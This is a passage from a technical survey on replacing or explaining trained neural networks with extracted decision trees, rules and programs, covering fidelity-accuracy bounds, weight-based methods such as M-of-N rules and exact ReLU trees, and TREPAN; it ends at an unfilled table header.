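# Replacing trained neural networks with decision trees, rule sets and code extracted from them

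## What extraction is and how its losses are measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, built from layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, applies a fixed curve to the total, and passes the result to the next layer. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network often predicts well but is very hard to understand. Craven's *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996) gave reasons that still hold: a network has too many weights to take in, the effect of one input depends on the values of the others, and a concept meaningful to a doctor or an engineer is usually spread over many units. Craven was writing about networks with hundreds or thousands of weights, and large ones now have billions.

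People can read other kinds of model, such as decision trees, rule sets and programs. A decision tree is a branching series of tests. Craven gives an invented example for heart disease, which first tests the result of a resting ECG, then the patient's sex or cholesterol, and ends in a leaf labelled "disease" or "okay". A rule set is a list of if-then statements. A program is ordinary code, which can contain trees and rules as well as arithmetic, loops and memory.

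Extraction means building a readable model (a decision tree, rule set or program) from a trained network. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* defines the task as using a trained network and its training data to produce a description that people can comprehend and that classifies inputs the way the network does. The network is called the *teacher* (many papers write "oracle"), and the extracted model is the *surrogate*. The surrogate can then run in place of the teacher.

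One of Craven's examples is small enough to check by hand. It has five yes/no inputs and a single output unit. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, the constant is −9, and the output is yes when the total exceeds zero. Three rules reproduce it exactly:

- yes if inputs 1, 2 and 3 are all on;
- yes if inputs 1 and 2 are on and input 5 is off;
- yes if inputs 1 and 3 are on and input 5 is off.

When the second rule applies, the total is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, and inputs 3 and 4 can only raise it or leave it unchanged, so the output is yes whatever they are. Of the 32 possible inputs, the network and the rules give yes on the same eight. Real networks have far too many possible inputs to check them all this way, and an exact rule list can be too long for anyone to read. Most extraction is therefore approximate, and its losses need to be measured.

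Query-based extraction feeds inputs, called *queries*, to the teacher and fits a surrogate to the recorded outputs. Weight-based extraction translates the teacher's weights or activations into rules or code. Older papers call these approaches "pedagogical" and "decompositional" respectively, terms from a 1995 taxonomy that the surveys listed in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) still use.

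### Explaining a network and replacing it

An extracted tree can explain a network or replace it, and researchers have often confused the two purposes. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) separates rule extraction *for* neural networks, where the rules explain a network that stays in use, from rule extraction *using* neural networks, where the network is a tool for finding good rules. An error in the extracted surrogate misleads its readers if the network still makes the decisions, but causes wrong decisions if the surrogate has replaced the network.

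Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, criticises the use of extracted models as explanations. An explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a reader cannot tell which 10%. If the agreement were perfect, nobody would need the original network. Rudin also describes a model of reoffending that uses age and criminal record but not race. Because race correlates with both, a surrogate could imitate the model fairly well with a rule about race. That rule would be false as an explanation of the model. If the surrogate replaced the model, the rule would accurately describe the new system, which would decide by race, and comparing the outputs of the two systems would barely reveal the change.

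Zhou concluded that anyone who wants a replacement should ignore agreement with the network and look only at whether the rules are correct. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, took the same position for systems that act in an environment. This seems right as a statement of the goal, but it goes a little too far as advice on what to measure, because checking correctness requires correct answers, which are often hard to get, while checking agreement requires only the network. The level of agreement also limits how much correctness can be lost in the replacement.

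### Fidelity, accuracy, return and size

*Fidelity*, which some papers call match accuracy, is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same output as the teacher. *Accuracy* is the share of inputs on which a model gives the correct answer. Craven and Shavlik computed both on test examples held out of the extraction. Craven's thesis explains that using held-out examples avoids overestimating the surrogate's performance, and that using real examples weights each kind of input by how often it occurs.

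Accuracy makes little sense for a *policy*, a function that maps the state of an environment (such as the position of a robot arm) to an action. Bewley points out that the tasks policies perform have no list of correct actions to check against. Performance is instead measured by the *return*, the total reward a policy collects over an episode. Some authors discount later rewards by a constant factor per step.

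Returns from different tasks have no common scale. On Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that has to swing its tip above a line, faster swings earn returns closer to zero, and −100 counts as solved. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) reports −84.3 for the teacher network and −85.1 for a logic program extracted from it. The difference is within the noise. On LunarLander, a landing task that needs finer control, the same method left a real gap between the program and its teacher. To compare across tasks, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues rescaled returns so that a random policy and the teacher mark the two ends of the scale (*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, 2025).

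*Size* is used as a proxy for readability, which is hard to measure directly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, formulates extraction as a trade-off between a fidelity term and a term that rewards sparse models. Size can be counted in several ways. For trees, Craven and Shavlik counted internal nodes (the tests) and also the symbols inside the tests, because a test such as "at least two of these three conditions hold" is one node but three symbols. The two counts can rank trees in opposite orders. On a task of recognising protein-coding DNA, one standard tree-learning method produced trees with 155 nodes and 155 symbols, and another, which allowed such compound tests, produced trees with 66 nodes and 455 symbols. Rule sets are usually measured by the number of rules and of conditions per rule, and programs by lines of code. *Weights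 to Code* (2026) reports programs of 22 to 31 lines from one-layer transformers (small relatives of the networks behind chatbots) trained on toy tasks.

Kohler and colleagues object to relying on node counts alone, since a person following one decision reads only a single path through the tree. They translated every policy into plain Python and measured its length in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy, and its running time per decision, as a proxy for that of following one decision. Trees ran faster than small neural networks, but a network's code could be shorter than that of a tree with a similar number of parameters.

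### How much accuracy a disagreement can cost

Suppose both models face the same N test inputs. Let $c_S(x)$ be 1 if the surrogate is right on input $x$ and 0 if it is wrong, and let $c_T(x)$ be the same for the teacher. Then

$$\text{accuracy}_S - \text{accuracy}_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \big(c_S(x) - c_T(x)\big).$$

Where the two give the same output, they are both right or both wrong, and the term is zero. Where they differ, the term is −1, 0 or 1. So the sum cannot exceed the number of disagreements in either direction, and that number is N × (1 − fidelity). Hence

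$$|\text{accuracy}_S - \text{accuracy}_T| \le 1 - \text{fidelity}.$$

The full rule list that *NN2Rules* (2022) extracts agrees with the network on every input, so it has the same accuracy. Shortening the list slightly lowers both its fidelity (how often it agrees with the network) and its accuracy. In reinforcement learning, the relationship between fidelity and return is less simple, because a single different action at a bad moment can end an episode.

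The bound assumes the worst, namely that every disagreement goes the same way. In a task with two classes one can say more. If the surrogate says yes and the teacher says no, exactly one of them is right. Every disagreement is then either a loss (the teacher was right) or a gain (the teacher was wrong), and

accuracy lost = share of losses − share of gains.

Here is an invented example. A teacher classifies 100 test inputs into two classes and gets 90 right. Three trees imitate it:

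| | Disagreements, teacher right | Disagreements, teacher wrong | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 6 | 2 | 92% | 86% |
| Tree B | 2 | 6 | 92% | 94% |
| Tree C | 2 | 0 | 98% | 88% |

Trees A and B have the same fidelity, and the bound allows either of them an accuracy anywhere from 82% to 98%. A is four points less accurate than the network, while B is four points more accurate. C has the highest fidelity of the three but is six points less accurate than B. Zhou cites half a dozen papers in which extracted rules, like B, generalised better than the network they came from, and notes that pushing such rules to 100% fidelity would reduce their accuracy to the network's.

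With more than two classes, the teacher and the surrogate can give different wrong answers, so some disagreements don't affect accuracy. The accuracy lost is the share of inputs on which only the teacher was right minus the share on which only the surrogate was right.

Craven extracted a tree from a network that predicted whether the dollar would rise or fall against the German mark the next day. The network was right on 61.6% of the test days and the tree on 60.6%, but the tree's fidelity was low, as the two agreed on only about 80% of the days. They therefore differed on about 20 days in every 100, and the tree was right on nine or ten of those. The tree lost only one point of accuracy despite its low fidelity because the network was not much better than chance.

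Low fidelity reduces accuracy more when the teacher is excellent than when it is mediocre, because the tree has fewer of the teacher's errors to correct. If the teacher in the table had been right on 99 of the 100 inputs, a tree with 92% fidelity could have corrected at most one error. At least seven of its eight disagreements would have been new mistakes, and its accuracy would have been at most 93%.

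For the same reason, it can help to copy only some of the teacher's decisions. In *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (2026), the teacher is a language network that classifies tweets, with an accuracy of 82.7% on its training tweets and 77.8% on the test tweets. A logic circuit fitted to all its decisions would also copy its mistakes, so the paper fits the circuit only on the 2,695 training tweets that the teacher got right.

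Chance can distort all of these measurements when the test set is small. The McNemar test, which Craven uses to compare classifiers, counts only the inputs that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. Its statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum plus one. For tree A that is 16/9, or about 1.8, well below the 3.84 usually required for significance, so tree A's four-point loss on 100 inputs could easily be chance.

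In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) proved a version of the bound that covers untested inputs. It counts the two models' disagreements on a random sample of unlabelled inputs, then computes the highest disagreement rate compatible with that count at a chosen confidence. With that confidence, one model's true error rate exceeds the other's by at most this rate. Among other uses, they propose the bound as a guarantee for anyone replacing one model with another. By their formula, zero disagreements in 100 inputs is still compatible with a disagreement rate of 4.5% at 99% confidence. With zero disagreements in 1,000 inputs, the figure falls to about 0.46%.

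The guarantee can also be very loose. In one of their image experiments, a simplified network had a test error of 15.0% and the full network 5.8%. The disagreement term added about 15 points to the guaranteed upper limit on the full network's error, although that error was nine points lower than the simplified network's.

### Why one figure is not enough

Dropping input 5 from the rules for Craven's five-input network leaves a single rule, which answers yes if input 1 and at least one of inputs 2 and 3 are on. This shorter rule differs from the network on 4 of the 32 possible input combinations, all with input 5 on, so its fidelity is 87.5%.

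Now suppose the inputs describe patients, and the output is whether to give a treatment. Input 5 marks a condition that counts against the treatment, and one patient in fifty has it. If the other inputs are evenly spread, fidelity is 99.5% across all patients but 75% among those with the condition. In every error, the extracted model recommends a treatment that the network would have withheld.

All three percentages are correct. They differ because the test inputs differ, and a single average doesn't show where the disagreements are. Scoring on real held-out data, as Craven did, weights errors by how often they will occur, but the data may include very few rare cases, and the score no longer applies if the inputs change after the network is replaced. The survey on combinatorial optimisation notes that there are various options between agreement on every possible input and agreement on a finite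 sample.

The problem is worse for policies, because a policy's actions determine which states come next. Bewley distinguishes fidelity on the states the teacher visits, on the states the surrogate visits when it runs, and on states chosen as important. The three measures generally differ, and fidelity provably ranks some pairs of policies in the wrong order. In a driving task that Bewley describes, the largest trees scored above 99.9% on held-out data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

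Some disagreements between a network and the tree extracted from it may matter little. Craven extracted a tree from a network that controlled the lifts in a simulated ten-storey building, and the two chose the same action in roughly 90% of states. Nearly all the disagreements were in states where the network rated stopping and continuing as about equally good, so they may have had very little effect. Craven compared actions rather than waiting times, so the test doesn't show whether passengers would have noticed a difference.

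## Reading rules and trees out of a network's weights

The earliest extraction methods read rules from the weights of one unit at a time. In the networks of the late 1980s, each hidden unit passed the weighted sum of its inputs through an S-shaped curve, so after training its output was usually close to 0 or 1. Rounding the output to exactly 0 or 1 turns the unit into a switch that is on when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold. If the inputs are yes/no, one can list the combinations that turn the switch on, and each combination is a rule. Doing this for every hidden and output unit gives a rule set for the whole network, with the hidden units as intermediate conditions.

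Saito and Nakano (1988), who worked on a medical diagnosis network, and Fu (1991) searched for such combinations. This kind of search returns the three rules for Craven's five-input network. The search grows quickly with the number of inputs, because a rule can require each input to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it. A unit with n inputs therefore has $3^n$ candidate rules, which is 243 for five inputs and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Limiting the number of conditions per rule keeps the search short but misses every longer rule.

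### M-of-N rules

Even a complete list can be useless to a reader. A unit that switches on whenever any five of its ten inputs are on needs 252 separate if-then rules, although "at least 5 of these 10" covers all of them. Towell and Shavlik (1993) built an extraction method around such M-of-N conditions. They designed it for knowledge-based networks, in which a programmer first translates an expert's rough rules into units and weights, and training on examples then corrects them. The method reads the corrected rules back out:

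1. For each unit, group the incoming connections that have similar weights.
2. Replace every weight in a group by the group's average.
3. Delete the groups that are too weak to affect whether the unit is on or off.
4. Retrain the thresholds, with the weights held fixed, to repair the damage done by averaging.
5. Write one rule per unit, which compares the weighted count of true conditions in each group with the threshold.
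6. Where the arithmetic allows, simplify that rule to "at least M of these N".

Suppose a unit has six yes/no inputs with weights 4.1, 4.0, 4.0, 3.9, 0.3 and −0.2, and a threshold of 9.8. The first four form a group with an average weight of 4.0. The last two change the total by at most 0.3, which is never enough to change the outcome, so they can be dropped. Two inputs from the group add up to 8, below the threshold, and three add up to 12, above it. The rule is therefore "at least 3 of the first 4 are yes", and in this case it matches the original unit on all 64 input combinations.

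Towell and Shavlik reported that on DNA-recognition problems the extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the networks and more accurate than the rules found by the earlier searches. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, also credit the method with higher fidelity than several rivals. But the method depends on weights that fall into groups. Weights in a knowledge-based network tend to do so because the connections that come from the expert's rules all start at about the same strength. An ordinary network starts from random weights, and there is no particular reason for them to cluster. Craven therefore extended the method with soft weight-sharing, which pulls weights towards a few common values during training. This makes extraction easier by changing how the network is trained, so it doesn't help anyone who has to replace an existing network.

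### Checking a single rule

Thrun's (1995) validity interval analysis tries to prove candidate rules, and it does not need on-off units or clustered weights. It assumes that a rule is false, gives every unit an interval of possible values, and uses linear programming to narrow the intervals by passing them forwards and backwards through the layers. If any interval becomes empty, the assumption cannot be true, so the rule holds for every input it covers.

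A small network shows how this goes. It has two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden ReLU units (a ReLU outputs its total if that is positive and zero otherwise):

$$f(x) = \text{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - \text{relu}(x_1 - x_2),$$

and it answers yes if f > 0. The candidate rule is "if $x_1 \ge 0.5$ and $x_2 \ge 0.6$, then yes". Under these conditions the first unit outputs between 0.1 and 1, and the second between 0 and 0.4. So f could apparently be as low as −0.3, and a single forward pass settles nothing.

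Now assume that the answer is no, so f ≤ 0. The first output is then no larger than the second, which puts both between 0.1 and 0.4. So $x_1 + x_2$ is at most 1.4 and $x_1 - x_2$ is at least 0.1, which confines $x_1$ to between 0.7 and 0.8 and $x_2$ to between 0.6 and 0.65. With those inputs, the first unit outputs at least 0.3 and the second at most 0.2, so f is at least 0.1. This contradicts the assumption and proves the rule.

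If the method finds no contradiction, the result is inconclusive. It gives each unit its own interval and does not track which values can occur together, so it fails to prove some true rules. It also only checks rules, so they have to come from another source. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) classes it with methods that treat the network as a black box, although it needs the weights to update the intervals.

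### The exact tree of a ReLU network

For a ReLU network, one can do better than check rules one by one. Each hidden unit is either off, and contributes nothing, or on, and passes its total through unchanged. Once it is known which units are on, the network is just a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The example network has two hidden units and so four on-off patterns:

| $x_1+x_2-1$ | $x_1-x_2$ | f in this region | Answer |
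|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | no |
| off | on | $x_2 - x_1$, which is negative | no |
| on | off | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which is positive | yes |
| on | on | $2x_2 - 1$ | yes if $x_2 > 0.5$ |

Both patterns that can give a yes require $x_1 + x_2 > 1$. In the last row the other condition is $x_2 > 0.5$. In the third row $x_2$ is at least as large as $x_1$ and the two add up to more than 1, so $x_2 > 0.5$ is true there anyway. The network is therefore equivalent to

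"yes if $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ and $x_2 > 0.5$",

for every input, with a fidelity of 100%. As a tree, this is two tests and three leaves. The first test compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, and a tree with such tests is called *oblique* (many papers write "multivariate"). The second looks at a single feature, as all the tests in an *axis-aligned* tree do.

The same procedure works for any number of layers. Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the weights of two successive layers, and let $A_1$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each first-layer unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. With the constants folded into the weights, the second layer's totals are $W_2 A_1 W_1 x$, which are again weighted sums of the original inputs. The tree therefore tests the first-layer units one after another, and their on/off pattern determines which weighted sums it tests for the second layer. This continues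 through the layers to a leaf that holds a formula for the output. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree of this kind. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) adds the tests needed when a controller picks the action with the highest output. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) uses the conversion to turn policy networks into oblique trees.

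The extracted tree can be exponentially larger than the network, since N hidden units give a tree of depth N with up to $2^N$ leaves. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, notes that a first layer of 64 units already gives $2^{64}$ branches. Jaakkola and Lee, in *Locally Constant Networks*, show that M neurons are enough to represent an oblique tree with $2^M$ leaves, because the branches share parameters. That compactness is lost when the tree is written out in full, because each branch then needs its own parameters.

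But $2^N$ is only an upper bound, because many patterns impose contradictory conditions that no input can satisfy. With two inputs, each first-layer unit draws a line across the plane, and 64 lines divide a plane into at most 2,081 regions. The number of possible patterns grows fastest when there are many inputs as well as many units.

In Aytekin's smallest example, a network with two hidden layers of two units, trained to compute the square of a number between −2.5 and 2.5, becomes a tree with 16 leaves. Many of the tree's tests are redundant (if x < −1.16, then x < 0.32 must also be true), and removing them reduces the tree to five leaves. The five formulas are easy to inspect. Above x = 1 the network computes 3.47x − 2.83 however large x gets, so for x = 10 it returns about 32 instead of 100. Between −0.12 and 0.21 it returns negative numbers, which no square can be. These errors come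 from the original network, and any exact surrogate reproduces them.

The small tree also needs less arithmetic than the network, averaging about 2 multiplications or additions per input against 16, though it stores 14 parameters against the network's 13. On a two-input classification task, the tree stores 39 parameters and the network 15. Aytekin's claim that *any* network is a decision tree includes trees of infinite width. As Aytekin notes, a single unit with a smooth activation function such as tanh already gives such a tree, and a finite tree requires approximating the curve with straight pieces.

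Nguyen and colleagues tested exact conversion on a wider range of tasks, with 18 classification datasets and two tasks of steering a simulated sheepdog. All their networks had two hidden layers of five ReLU units, which gives 1,024 possible activation patterns. After they discarded contradictory rules, the average number left ranged from 10 to 110 across the classification datasets, and was 232 and 282 for the two sheepdog tasks. Fidelity was 100% throughout, so the conversion lost no accuracy.

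The exact tree can be hard to read. Its rules averaged 9 to 11 conditions, each a weighted sum of the inputs. C5, a standard algorithm for growing axis-aligned trees, was trained on the same networks' answers and mostly needed two to five conditions per rule, each about one feature. On a room occupancy dataset, C5 reached a fidelity of 99.95% with two or three rules, where the exact tree had 13 or 14. On the balance dataset, C5 reached only 84.6% with 19 rules, while the exact tree reached 100% with 20. The exact tree's extra complexity is therefore useful when the network's decision boundary runs diagonally across the features, but otherwise it mostly just makes the rules harder to read.

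Nguyen and colleagues also tried a compromise called Extended C-Net, which grows a C5 tree on the last hidden layer and rewrites only that tree's tests in terms of the inputs. It gave 97.5% fidelity with nine rules on the balance data. On HIGGS, a large particle-physics dataset, it gave 86.8% fidelity with 43 rules, while the exact conversion needed 110.

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent attempt to make exact conversion practical. Its algorithm, RENTT, runs the training data through the network, records the patterns that occur, and builds only those branches. The tree therefore can't have more leaves than there are training examples, however large $2^N$ is. On three small datasets, the running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power 1.3 to 1.5. Extrapolating to 10,000 hidden units, Monke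 and colleagues estimate that RENTT would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, compared with about $10^{49}$ years for the algorithm of Nguyen and colleagues. They warn that image tasks may still be impractical.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to switch the network off, because an input with a pattern absent from the training data has no leaf to reach. RENTT can add the missing branch, but only by using the network's weights. Monke and colleagues don't expect people to read the trees. They use them to calculate how much each feature contributed to a decision, which explains the network but doesn't replace it.

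### Approximating layer by layer

If the exact tree is too big, one can still work through the layers but approximate each step. DeepRED (2016) first grows a tree that predicts the network's answer from the activations of the last hidden layer, which gives rules such as "if unit 3 is above 0.4 and unit 7 is below 0.1, then class A". For each condition in these rules, like "unit 3 is above 0.4", it grows another tree that predicts from the layer below whether the condition holds. It repeats this until the conditions involve only input features.

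The number of rules grows rapidly in the substitution. If a rule has three conditions and each can come true in ten ways, the substitution produces 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 rules, and the next layer multiplies them again. ECLAIRE, a method by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, avoids this with two changes. It grows a separate tree from each hidden layer to the network's answer, which removes the chain of layer-to-layer approximations. It also translates a rule's conditions together, by growing one tree on the input features that predicts whether the whole "if" part is true. The numbers of rules then add up instead of multiplying. The resulting rules form one set, which decides by majority vote.

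Their experiments compare ECLAIRE with an improved version of DeepRED and with a C5 tree trained on the network's predictions for the training inputs. Each table cell gives accuracy, fidelity and the number of rules, averaged over five splits of the data.

| Task | Network's accuracy | DeepRED | ECLAIRE | C5 on the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (synthetic) | 96.6% | 87.3%, 88.1%, 9,150 | 91.8%, 91.4%, 87 | 52.6%, 53%, 1 |
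| Breast cancer, ER status | 97.9% | 92.0%, 92.3%, 4,141 | 94.1%, 94.7%, 48 | 92.7%, 93.0%, 22 |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 91.2% | 88.9%, 89.3%, 599 | 88.9%, 89.4%, 30 | 87.9%, 89.3%, 13 |
| MAGIC (particle physics) | 86.3% | 78.7%, 81.0%, 5,143 | 84.6%, 87.4%, 396 | 82.8%, 85.4%, 58 |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 97.9% | 84.2%, 86.4%, 263 | 91.4%, 94.6%, 1,485 | 91.5%, 94.1%, 151 |
| Letter recognition | 95.0% | 4.1%, 4.1%, 16,203 | 55.7%, 55.7%, 1,219 | 60.8%, 60.3%, 468 |

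The table's accuracy of 97.9% for the MiniBooNE network cannot be right. ECLAIRE's rules agree with the network on 94.6% of inputs and are correct on 91.4%, so by the bound on accuracy loss the network's accuracy can be at most 96.8%. The reported figure and its margin of error are identical to those for the first breast-cancer network, so this looks like a copying mistake.

ECLAIRE clearly beats DeepRED. Its advantage over the C5 tree, which ignores the weights, is much smaller. In the four middle rows, its fidelity is 0.1 to 2 points higher than C5's, but it uses two to ten times as many rules. On letter recognition, which has 26 classes, it does worse than C5. Adding the raw inputs as an extra layer raises its accuracy to 64.9%, slightly above C5's but still too low to replace a network that is right 95% of the time.

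Looking inside the network helps on the XOR task, where each example has ten random features and the answer depends on whether exactly one of the first two is above a half. Neither feature is informative alone, so a tree that picks one test at a time finds no good first test, and with 1,000 examples C5 returned no conditions. The network's hidden layers have already combined the two features, so a tree grown on them can find a useful split. However, C5 had only the original examples, while TREPAN and its relatives can query the network on any number of new ones.

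The accuracies in the tumour-type row make the rules look better than they are. About 91% of the patients belong to one class, so a model that always predicts that class would be more accurate than every rule set in the row. AUC, the chance that a model scores a random member of one class above a random member of the other, is a better measure here. The network's AUC was 88.4% and that of ECLAIRE's rules was 77.4%, a loss of 11 points, compared with two points for accuracy.

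### When the weights make a hard problem easy

These results leave it unclear whether access to the weights should help much. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, proves that it does under certain conditions. Suppose that a network with yes/no inputs has learned a function that some small decision tree computes exactly, and the task is to find that tree. Finding the smallest tree that fits a set of random examples is NP-hard, so no known algorithm stays fast as the problem grows, and most computer scientists think none exists. The problem remains NP-hard even if one can query the network on any input. If all inputs are equally likely, faster query algorithms exist, but none runs in polynomial time.

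Boix-Adserà's way round this is an assumption about the network's internal representation. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the list of all the activations inside the network on input x. Each path that starts at the root of the tree corresponds to an AND of conditions, such as "$x_3$ is on and $x_7$ is off". The assumption is that for each such path S there are coefficients $w_S$, with a total size (norm) of at most τ, such that

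$$w_S \cdot \varphi(x) = \text{AND}_S(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

In other words, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to tell whether an input follows that path. This is a version of the linear representation hypothesis, which has a good deal of evidence in trained networks, though not specifically for tree paths.

Under this assumption, the algorithm has a search phase and an assembly phase. The search starts with the empty path and adds one condition at a time, so each candidate path is an AND of conditions. For each candidate, the algorithm fits a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations trained to predict whether the AND is true, and keeps the candidate only if the probe succeeds with small coefficients. By assumption, the tree's own paths always pass this test. The main lemma in the proof shows that at most $2^{3k+4}\tau^2 B^2$ different ANDs of k conditions can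 pass, where B is the largest norm that $\varphi(x)$ reaches, which limits the size of the search. The assembly phase uses dynamic programming to find the tree with the highest fidelity among all trees made from the surviving paths.

The running time is polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of units, the size of the tree, τ, B and $2^r$, where r is the tree's depth. If all inputs are equally likely, the factor $2^r$ disappears. Learning such a tree from random examples is conjectured to take about $d^r$ steps for d inputs. With 100 inputs and depth 5, $2^r$ is 32 and $d^r$ is ten billion.

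Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks trained to imitate random trees of depth 2 to 5 over 100 inputs. Accuracy depended heavily on how many candidates the algorithm kept in each round. For trees of depth 5, keeping ten gave trees that matched the true ones on only 69% to 81% of inputs. Keeping 1,000 gave trees that matched perfectly in four of five cases and on 97% of inputs in the fifth, after about 540,000 probes out of about 2.5 billion possible ANDs. This is good evidence that networks trained on trees represent the paths linearly. We can conclude little from it about networks trained on anything else, and Boix-Adserà acknowledges that some networks learn functions no small tree can compute.

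The theory also addresses how many sample inputs extraction needs. If every network in a class has an arbitrarily close match in the target class, the number depends only on the tolerated error and the desired confidence, not on the size of either class. This result does not guarantee a fast algorithm. If there is no close match and the aim is the best available imitation, the number also depends on the target class, and for some classes no finite number is enough.

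## Growing a decision tree from a classifier's answers

The C5 trees in the comparison with ECLAIRE learned only from the network's answers to its training examples. TREPAN ("trees parroting networks"), which Craven and Shavlik presented in 1995, grows a decision tree from the network's answers to both its training examples and new inputs. Because TREPAN uses only inputs and outputs, it works on any classifier, and Craven also applied it to groups of twenty networks with combined answers.

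### Why ordinary trees run short of data

C4.5, the standard tree-learning program of the time and the predecessor of C5, starts with all the training examples at the root. It tries every available test, keeps the one that separates the classes best, sends the examples down the branches and repeats the search in each. To score the tests it uses entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is. If a share p of a group belongs to one of two classes, the group's entropy is

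$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 for an even mix and 0 for a group with a single class. The *information gain* of a test is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy of the groups after it, weighted by their sizes. (C4.5 and the 1995 version of TREPAN use a variant that also takes into account how evenly the test divides the group.)

As a decision tree gets deeper, fewer training examples are left for choosing each test. One of Craven and Shavlik's datasets describes 303 heart patients, and about 273 remain for training when a tenth are held out. A tree with four full levels of tests has eight tests on its lowest level, so C4.5 has to choose each of those from about 34 patients on average. With thirteen features, several of which allow many thresholds, some tests will separate 34 patients well by luck. Replacing the diagnoses with the network's answers doesn't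 add any patients. TREPAN makes up new patients and runs the network on them, so that it chooses every test from at least 1,000.

### The algorithm

1. Run the network on the training examples and use its answers as their labels.
2. Estimate the distribution of each feature separately. For a feature with a few possible values, count how often each occurs. For a continuous feature, place a narrow bell curve on every training value and average the curves.
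3. Start with a tree that is a single leaf.
4. Pick the open leaf with the largest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those on which the leaf's class matches the network's answer.
5. If fewer than 1,000 training examples arrive there, draw new inputs from the distributions in step 2, subject to every test on the path from the root, and label them with the network.
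6. Find the best single test, and try to improve it by adding conditions.
7. Create a new leaf for each outcome, and close any leaf that almost certainly holds only one class.
8. Return to step 4 until the tree has 15 tests or no open leaves remain.

The product in step 4 is the share of all inputs that reach the leaf and get an answer there that differs from the network's. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs with 90% agreement accounts for 4 percentage points of disagreement. A leaf that receives 10% of inputs with 55% agreement accounts for 4.5 points, so TREPAN splits that one first.

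In the 1995 experiments, TREPAN closed a leaf when it could establish with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the leaf's inputs belonged to one class. Two settings, both 0.05, determined these thresholds. With these settings, a formula in Craven's thesis requires 52 inputs, all of the same class, to close a leaf.

Drawing the new inputs is easy if every test on the path concerns one feature. If the path requires an age above 50, TREPAN draws ages from the part of the distribution above 50 and draws the other features as usual. Tests that can be satisfied in several ways take more work. In an example from the thesis, $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, $x_2$ is true half the time, and the path requires $x_1 > 0.4$ and then "$x_1 < 0.6$ or $x_2$ true". Once $x_1$ is above 0.4, the probability that $x_1 < 0.6$ is 1/3, and the probability that $x_2$ is true is still 1/2. TREPAN picks one of these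 two conditions with chances proportional to their probabilities, enforces it, and then draws the remaining values.

Craven's claim that this gives the joint distribution of the features under the tests is not quite right. Both conditions should hold together in 25% of the inputs at this node, but the procedure makes them hold together in 40%, because such inputs can arise whichever condition it enforces. TREPAN also draws each feature independently of the others, a cruder approximation that probably matters more. In a medical dataset, it could generate a patient who is both male and pregnant, and the network's classification of that patient would influence the tree.

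### Tests that count conditions

TREPAN's tests can be M-of-N conditions, like the rules that Towell and Shavlik read from a network's weights. The test 2-of-{a, not b, c} succeeds if at least two of its three conditions hold: a is true, b is false, c is true. This is equivalent to

(a and not b) or (a and c) or (not b and c).

A tree with single-feature tests needs five tests to express it: a at the root, b on both branches, and c in the two places where a and b do not determine the answer.

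TREPAN finds such tests by hill climbing. It starts from the best test with a single condition and makes small changes for as long as the score improves. Each change adds one condition and either keeps the required number m or raises it by one. Suppose the network computes exactly 2-of-{a, not b, c} and all inputs are equally likely. The test "a" has an information gain of 0.19. Adding "not b" gives either "a or not b" (m stays at 1) or "a and not b" (m rises to 2), each with a gain of 0.31. Adding c to either of these with m = 2 gives the full test, which has a gain of 1.

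A feature can appear in only one such test on any path, because finding an input that satisfies several overlapping tests could be a hard search problem.

Craven later kept the two best candidates at each step instead of one, reasoning that a search starting from "a" could miss a test built on "not a". This worry seems unfounded, because failing 2-of-{not a, not b, not c} is the same as passing 2-of-{a, b, c}, so both starting points can reach the same division of the inputs. When Craven compared the two searches in a related tree learner, keeping two candidates had no clear benefit.

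### What the trees lost

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four two-class tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where gene copying begins), recognising protein-coding DNA, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. The networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units. For comparison, C4.5 and ID2-of-3 learned trees directly from the training data. ID2-of-3, like TREPAN, uses m-of-n tests.

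| Task | Network's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity | C4.5's accuracy | ID2-of-3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
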